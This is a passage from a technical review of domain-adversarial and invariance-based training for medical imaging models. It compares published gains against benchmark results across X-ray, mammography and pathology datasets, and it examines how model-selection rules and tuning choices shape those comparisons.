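### Comparing the gains

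Here are the four studies side by side, with Valliani and colleagues' figures converted to the usual scale:

| Study | Adversary works on | AUC without it | AUC with it | Target labels used to choose the model or its settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valliani and colleagues | Images | 0.714 | 0.731 | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues | Features | 0.830 | 0.866 | Yes, the test labels |
| Bolhassani and colleagues | Features | 0.647 | 0.831 | Yes, about 60 validation cases |
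| Bouaziz and Chebouba | Features, in pretraining | 0.780 | 0.724 | Yes, for the adversarial weight |

At least three of the four studies used some target labels, which unsupervised adaptation is supposed to do without. Valliani and colleagues' study is by far the largest and gives the most believable estimate of an average gain, but it tested image translation. Hossain and colleagues cover the most pairings with gradient reversal, and their true gain is probably smaller than 0.036. The elbow study's results fit either a large gain or a modest one. In the fourth study, the adversary failed to raise the AUC even though the team chose the adversary's weight partly by target AUC.

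### Hiding age, sex and race instead of the hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether hiding a patient's age, sex or race from a model makes it fairer, and whether the model stays fair at other hospitals. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Beth Israel, covering four diagnostic tasks, four patient attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race combined) and six training methods. Two of the methods, ordinary DANN and a version that matches features within each class, were adversarial. The outside test set combined five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

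The paper's main measure was the fairness gap, the difference between two patient groups in how often the model misses disease. With plain training, the gap between the youngest and oldest adults was 20 percentage points for an enlarged heart. Networks whose features revealed more about a patient's group tended to have larger gaps, and the correlations the paper highlights range from 0.59 to 0.82.

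At Beth Israel, DANN and some of the other methods closed the gap with little loss of AUC. But when recognising X-rays with no abnormal finding, fairer networks had worse F1 scores, and the accuracy of their predicted risks differed more between patient groups.

Networks with a high AUC at Beth Israel usually had a high AUC at the other hospitals too, but fairness did not transfer as reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the fairness gap at Beth Israel was negatively correlated with the gap at the other hospitals, and in three more the correlation was positive but weak. In those eight cases, picking the fairest network at Beth Israel would have improved fairness elsewhere only a little, or even worsened it.

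Yang and colleagues explain this by splitting the gap between groups at an outside hospital into the gap at the training hospital and the difference in how much the move harms each group. For example, a network trained at Stanford to recognise normal X-rays was almost equally accurate for men and women there. At Beth Israel, the rate at which it called sick patients healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points that the developers could not have predicted from the Stanford results.

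Despite this, hiding patient attributes seemed to help outside Beth Israel. Among networks with acceptable AUC, those whose features contained the least information about the attribute had smaller fairness gaps on outside data than the networks with the smallest gaps at Beth Israel. DANN also had the smallest average outside gap of the six methods. This is some of the more encouraging evidence for adversarial training in medical imaging, although it concerns fairness, not accuracy, at a new hospital.

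The statistical support is weaker than it looks. The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN against plain training across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. The team's test cannot give a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴ when it compares two groups of 42 results. They probably applied it to their 1,000 bootstrap averages, in which case drawing more averages can make the p-value as small as one likes. The 42 combinations are also not independent, since they share a training hospital and many of the same patients.

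Later work explains much of this. Under the theorem from Jones and colleagues, removal can help when the test data differ from the training data, which fits DANN's better results on outside data. Parikh and colleagues found the same loss of calibration that Yang and colleagues saw, and they tested the effect of disease rates changing after training. In an experiment on tabular data, they matched the features of two groups with equal rates of the outcome, then tested on data in which the rates differed. The gap in the share of people flagged grew from 0.02 to 0.19. When they matched the features within each class instead, the gap in error rates stayed small, at 0.05 before and 0.03 after. Their proof predicts this difference.

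Yang and colleagues measured the remaining information about patient groups with a linear probe, so they cannot rule out Parikh and colleagues' explanation that incomplete removal helps by regularising the network. Parikh and colleagues advise developers to reduce this information to the lowest level that still allows accurate and fair predictions, instead of removing all of it.

Some of the benefit at the training hospital may not require an adversary. LEACE is a formula applied once to frozen features, so it avoids the instability of adversarial training. When Askari and Golnari applied it to foundation-model features of Stanford X-rays, the age gap in underdiagnosis shrank. They did not test whether the smaller gap carried over to another hospital.

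## Head-to-head comparisons with plain training

Papers that propose or apply domain-adversarial training usually report a gain over plain training, as Hossain's and Bolhassani's teams did for radiographs. Benchmarks that compare many methods on the same data, with the same network and tuning budget, mostly show no gain, as with DANN in WILDS. Both results can be accurate because the conditions differ.

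### Why a paper and a benchmark can disagree

The baseline in a method paper is often weaker than it could be. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed with nine methods, including DANN, and seven image datasets, none of them medical. Plain training reached 85.7% on PACS, a benchmark of images in four styles, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result they list for any method. It also beat the best earlier results on three other datasets by 0.8 to 2 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and note that the older methods might gain as much from the same improvements.

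Copying scores from earlier papers also makes comparisons unreliable. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists published scores on PACS next to scores from new runs of the same methods. CORAL beats plain training in the published scores (86.2% to 85.5%) but loses to it in the new runs (82.9% to 84.1%).

Researchers may also tune their own method more than the baseline. Suppose a method's settings make no real difference, but its accuracy varies by chance from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a team tries 20 settings and reports the best test score, that score will be 3.7 points too high on average. The score of a baseline that the team ran once isn't inflated in this way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore gave every method 20 randomly drawn settings and repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks.

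Small test sets add more noise. With 100 test patients and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 3 percentage points. Teams also have little reason to publish a method that failed to beat the baseline, so the published gains are skewed upward.

Benchmarks can understate how well domain-adversarial training performs, because they usually fix one network and try only a few settings, and gradient reversal is sensitive to these choices. Their results are closer to what a developer can expect from modest effort than to the best the method can do.

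### Choosing the adversarial weight without target labels

A developer using DANN has to choose λ, the domain classifier's design and when to stop training, without target labels to check the choices against. This can leave many models to choose from. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026), which compares ways of choosing the stopping point but does not include DANN, saved 51 versions of the network from each training run. Doing the same for 20 combinations of λ and classifier design would give 1,020 candidate models.

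DomainBed compares three rules for choosing:

- **Training sites.** Set aside 20% of the images from each training site, pool them, and pick the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the new site resembles the training sites.
- **A further site.** Leave out each training site in turn, train on the others, and pick the settings with the best average accuracy on the sites left out. Then retrain on all of them. With four training sites and 20 settings, this takes 80 networks before the final one. It assumes that all sites, including the new one, are random draws from the same population of sites. Some benchmarks save effort by keeping one fixed site for tuning.
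- **The target itself.** Pick the model with the highest accuracy on labelled target images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and don't accept it as a valid way to compare methods. They limit it to 20 looks at the target, one per setting, and allow no early stopping.

Clinical studies of gradient reversal, such as the one on elbow fractures, have often used some form of the oracle.

The training-site rule probably favours a small λ, because it uses only images from the training sites, and Jones and colleagues showed that hiding the domain should not be expected to raise accuracy on those images. The chosen model may then be effectively the same as plain training, in which case a tie between the two would show little about the adversary. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks did not check for this.

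Accuracy at an additional site used for tuning is a poor guide to accuracy at the target site when the tuning site has peculiarities that the target lacks. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022), Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues compared accuracy on a tuning domain with accuracy on the test domain after every pass through the data. On coloured digits, the correlation was 0.8 for CORAL but only 0.31 for DANN. On Camelyon17, there was essentially no correlation for any method.

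### The ranking depends on the rule

The table shows each method's average accuracy over the seven DomainBed datasets, with its rank among the nine methods in brackets. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for learning features on which the same final classifier is best at every training site.

| Method | Chosen on training sites | Chosen on a further site | Chosen on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
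| CORAL | 67.2% (1st) | 63.9% (3rd) | 69.1% (joint 3rd) |
| Plain training | 67.0% (3rd) | 63.8% (4th) | 68.9% (6th) |
| MMD | 66.8% (joint 4th) | 64.7% (1st) | 69.4% (1st) |
| DANN | 66.4% (6th) | 61.2% (8th) | 68.2% (9th) |
| DANN matched within class | 66.1% (7th) | 61.1% (9th) | 68.7% (7th) |
| IRM | 66.0% (8th) | 62.9% (6th) | 69.2% (2nd) |

IRM moves from eighth place to second when researchers can look at the target data (the oracle rule). Most of that rise comes from one dataset of coloured digits, in which the link between colour and label changes between domains. A paper that tested IRM only on that dataset, with the oracle rule, could report a gain of about 12 points over plain training (70.2% against 58.5%). With the training-site rule, both methods score about 52% there.

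DANN is behind plain training under all three rules, by 0.6, 2.6 and 0.7 points. The 2.6-point gap comes mostly from the two digit datasets, where some DANN runs seem to have failed. On rotated digits, plain training reached 98.0% accuracy, while DANN averaged 89.1% with a standard error of 5.5 points.

DANN's results varied by benchmark. With the training-site rule, it had the best score of all nine methods on VLCS, a benchmark made from four collections of ordinary photographs (78.7%, against 77.4% for plain training). It also beat plain training on wildlife photographs from different camera locations, but scored 2 to 3 points lower on two benchmarks whose domains are mainly different styles of picture, such as drawings and paintings. The two gains are mildly encouraging, because differences between hospitals are more like differences between photograph collections than differences between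 picture styles. But only the gain on VLCS holds under all three rules.

### Chest X-rays and intensive-care records

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison of plain training and seven other methods on chest X-rays. They did not include DANN, and the most similar method they tested was CORAL. They trained on images from Beth Israel and Stanford and tested on images from San Juan Hospital in Spain. They used the NIH collection for the further-site rule. They tried ten random settings for each method and repeated the whole search five times.

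The task was to recognise either eight findings at once or pneumonia alone. The table gives the AUC on the Spanish data for five of the methods. GroupDRO gives the most weight to the training site with the highest loss, and VREx penalises differences in loss between sites.

| Task and rule | Plain | GroupDRO | IRM | VREx | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight findings, training sites | 0.862 | 0.856 | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.855 |
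| Eight findings, further site | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.850 |
| Pneumonia, training sites | 0.718 | 0.725 | 0.711 | 0.719 | 0.756 |
| Pneumonia, further site | 0.697 | 0.730 | 0.693 | 0.712 | 0.735 |

For the eight findings, plain training ranks first among the eight methods under one rule and fourth under the other. For pneumonia, it ranks fifth under both. The best result for any alternative is CORAL's lead of 0.038 on pneumonia, but that is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

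A network trained on San Juan's own labelled images outperformed all of the methods, reaching 0.894 for the eight findings and 0.841 for pneumonia. Zhang and colleagues point out that a hospital could train its own model, and that benchmarks rarely include this option.

The choice of rule mattered far more in an artificial test on intensive-care records, where the task was to predict death in hospital. The researchers added a false clue to each record that agreed with the outcome for about 90% of patients in the training regions, 50% in the tuning region and 10% in the test region. With settings chosen on the training regions, plain training had an AUC of 0.305 and the best of the other methods 0.400, both worse than guessing. With settings chosen on the tuning region, plain training reached 0.678 and the best other method 0.733. Changing the rule therefore raised the AUC of plain training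 by 0.37, while no other method beat plain training by more than 0.10 under either rule. However, the researchers had deliberately made the clue's reliability in the tuning region fall between its levels in the training and test regions, and a real developer doesn't know which hospital, if any, would fall in between.

On the unaltered records, the test region was no harder than the training regions, and a stronger invariance penalty made predictions there worse. A developer who adds the penalty as a precaution can therefore lose accuracy at a new site that needed no correction.

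### Mammograms from Egypt and Sweden

Vo, Zare and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Invariant Learning for Out-of-Domain Generalization on Multi-Site Mammogram Datasets*, compared plain training with IRM and VREx, again without DANN. They trained on five public collections from the United States, Portugal and Cyprus, and tested on one from Egypt and one from Sweden. The results, as AUC:

| Training | ConvNeXt, Egypt | ConvNeXt, Sweden | ResNet34, Egypt | ResNet34, Sweden |
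|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, fully optimised | 0.832 | 0.727 | 0.740 | 0.664 |
| IRM program, penalty set to zero | 0.798 | 0.669 | 0.652 | 0.549 |
| VREx | 0.785 | 0.596 | 0.672 | 0.628 |
| IRM | 0.709 | 0.580 | 0.436 | 0.495 |

The second row is also a form of plain training, and according to Vo and colleagues, papers on invariance methods usually use it as their baseline. With the ResNet34 network, VREx beats that baseline in both countries, by 0.020 and 0.079, so a paper with only this comparison would report a success. But VREx loses to fully optimised plain training by 0.068 and 0.036.

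The scores of the study's two plain versions differ by up to 0.115, so something in the training program other than the penalty lowers scores, and it may have lowered those of IRM and VREx too. The paper does not describe how the team chose the penalty weights, and it gives one score per model without intervals. The results therefore support careful plain training as the best of the four recipes, but they are weaker evidence that the penalties themselves reduce performance.

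Accuracy would have given a very different ranking. On the Swedish images, the ResNet34 trained with IRM had the highest accuracy, 99.0%, but an AUC no better than guessing. Cancer is so rare in that collection that a model can score this well by labeling almost everyone healthy.

### Thirty methods on tissue slides

The largest clinical benchmark that includes DANN is in pathology. Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology*, ran 30 methods on three tasks:

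- finding tumour in the Camelyon17 patches, with each of the five hospitals held out in turn;
- telling mitotic figures from lookalikes in five tumour types from the 2022 MIDOG challenge;
- finding tumour in HISTOPANTUM, a new set of 281,142 patches from four kinds of cancer, with each kind held out in turn.

They used a ResNet-50 for every method and chose models with the training-site rule only. They then repeated everything on small subsets of the data, for a total of 7,560 training runs. The table gives F1 in per cent on the domains left out of training:

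| Method | Camelyon17 | Mitotic figures | HISTOPANTUM | Average | Average, small subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on tissue images | 95.2 | 76.1 | 91.7 | 87.7 | 85.4 |
| Stain augmentation | 96.1 | 76.0 | 87.3 | 86.5 | 82.7 |
| Stain normalisation | 92.9 | 73.9 | 86.2 | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| CORAL | 95.9 | 74.9 | 78.0 | 82.9 | 79.7 |
| Plain training | 95.4 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 82.6 | 81.9 |
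| DANN matched within class | 90.9 | 74.3 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.3 |
| DANN | 91.5 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 80.9 | 77.3 |

DANN ranked 27th of 30 methods on both the full and the small datasets, while plain training ranked 17th on the full datasets and 8th on the small ones. Most methods scored within a few points of each other, so the exact ranks mean little, but DANN scored below plain training on every task at both sizes.

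The gap on the full Camelyon17 set was 3.9 points of F1, much smaller than DANN's 13.6-point accuracy deficit in WILDS. About half of each hospital's patches here were tumour, so the domain classifier could not use differences in class rates to tell hospitals apart. That fits the earlier explanation for the WILDS result, although this benchmark also trained on four hospitals instead of three. The remaining gap suggests that gradient reversal can reduce accuracy even without such differences.

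The two best methods, pretraining on tissue images and stain augmentation, are additions to plain training. The pretraining used 19 million tissue patches instead of everyday photographs. Its lead on HISTOPANTUM is partly unfair because the HISTOPANTUM patches come from the same public archive as the pretraining patches, as Zamanitajeddin and colleagues acknowledge.

Plain training scored 77.6 on the full HISTOPANTUM set and 87.3 on a subset with only 3% of the patches. The subset's test sets are random samples of the full ones, so they should be about equally hard. The difference is most likely due to the length of training. Every network made about 30 passes through its data, so those trained on the full set took about 33 times as many steps and had more time to specialise in the training cancers. Held-out patches from those same cancers would not reveal this. Some methods may rank above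 plain training on the full set only because they slowed this specialisation. DANN also scored higher on the subset, rising from 77.0 to 84.4, but stayed behind plain training.

Each method was tuned with only three random draws of its hyperparameters. DANN might do better with more, but developers would still need a way to choose the better settings without target labels.

### Where the error at a new site comes from

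A single score at the new site does not show what went wrong. Galstyan and colleagues split the error into four parts by measuring it in four ways, three of them on the new site's images with the feature extractor frozen. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| What is measured | Error | Increase | Name of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model at the training sites | 4% | 4 | Underfitting |
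| The best final layer for the new site alone, at the new site | 10% | 6 | Inseparability |
| One final layer fitted to all sites together, at the new site | 13% | 3 | Misalignment |
| The model as trained, at the new site | 25% | 12 | Classifier non-invariance |

Underfitting means the network has not learned its task even at the training sites, which happens when λ is too large. Inseparability means the features do not separate sick from healthy patients at the new site, so even a final layer trained on that site's labels would fail. With misalignment, sick and healthy patients are separable at each site, but no single final layer works for every site. With classifier non-invariance, such a layer exists, but training did not find it. Domain-adversarial training targets misalignment, and it can make underfitting and inseparability worse by removing useful features.

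Galstyan and colleagues applied this analysis to seven methods, including DANN. On coloured digits, most methods made the features of the training domains indistinguishable, but the features of unseen domains still differed, and the error on those domains was usually above 80%. The features separated the classes in every domain, so the errors came from misalignment or the wrong final layer. Albuquerque's and Sicilia's bounds for domain generalisation allow this outcome.

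On Camelyon17, the better models failed mainly through inseparability, meaning that their features no longer distinguished tumour from normal tissue at the unseen hospital. Error there did not correlate with how well a classifier could tell the hospitals apart. Even with plain training, the hospitals became harder to distinguish after the first few passes through the data, and the features for the unseen hospital then became less reliable.

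The team then took a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels on everyday photographs, froze it, and trained only the final layer. The error at the test hospital was 7.0%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch, although the hospitals remained easy to distinguish in the frozen features. Part of the gain must come from the pretraining, since the networks differ in that as well as in the freezing. The result shows that a model can work at a new hospital even when its features can be used to identify the source of an image. Gradient reversal cannot help in this set-up because it acts by changing the feature extractor, which is frozen.

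### A smaller gap with a worse score

Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, argue that invariance penalties often shrink the gap between error at the training sites and error at a new site, but raise training-site error by more. For example, if plain training has 5% error at the training sites and a gap of 10 points, its error at the new site is 15%. A penalty that cuts the gap to 7 points but raises training-site error to 9% results in 16% error at the new site.

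The original WILDS results compare plain training with CORAL on nine problems. CORAL had the smaller drop in score between the training domains and the new domain on seven of them, but plain training scored higher on the new domain on seven. A paper that reports only the drop between sites could therefore make a worse model look more robust.

Their remedy is to reduce the penalty using only updates that stay close to those of plain training, within a limit that tightens as training continues. They report gains from adding this to CORAL and two other methods, none of them adversarial. They say it does not apply when a shortcut, such as recognising the hospital where most pneumonia patients are, raises accuracy at the training sites, because a model then has to give up some of that accuracy to do well elsewhere.

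### The case against relying on invariant features alone

Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*. Suppose that some features of a scan relate to the diagnosis in the same way at every site, and that the rest of the scan adds diagnostic information whose meaning varies by site. They prove that the best predictor using only the stable features then does worse at every site than the best predictor for that site using the whole scan.

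The proof compares the stable predictor with one fitted to each site separately. A model trained elsewhere has not learned what the unstable information means at a new hospital, so the theorem does not guarantee that using that information there will help. Experiments have to test whether it does.

MaskGen gives a segmentation network both the scan and the features of a frozen network trained to be stable across types of scan. At each training step, it hides a random selection of these inputs so that the segmentation network can't depend on the scan alone. The MaskGen paper compares it with plain training and seven other methods on six datasets, using the same strong augmentations for every method and tuning the main setting of each baseline. The comparison leaves out DANN because it covers only methods that need neither domain labels nor target images.

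Combining the stable features with the scan, at a masking rate of 50%, worked better than training on the stable features alone on five of the six validation sets. MaskGen had the best average rank on the test sets. Its gains were largest when the type of scan changed. For example, when the images of blood vessels changed from CT to MRI, the Dice score rose from 24.6 with plain training to 47.8 with MaskGen.

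The dataset that most closely resembles deployment at a new hospital contains prostate MRI from several sites. Plain training scored 83.0 on it and MaskGen scored 84.7. The default nnU-Net scored 71.6, so the training recipe affected the score much more than the handling of invariance did.
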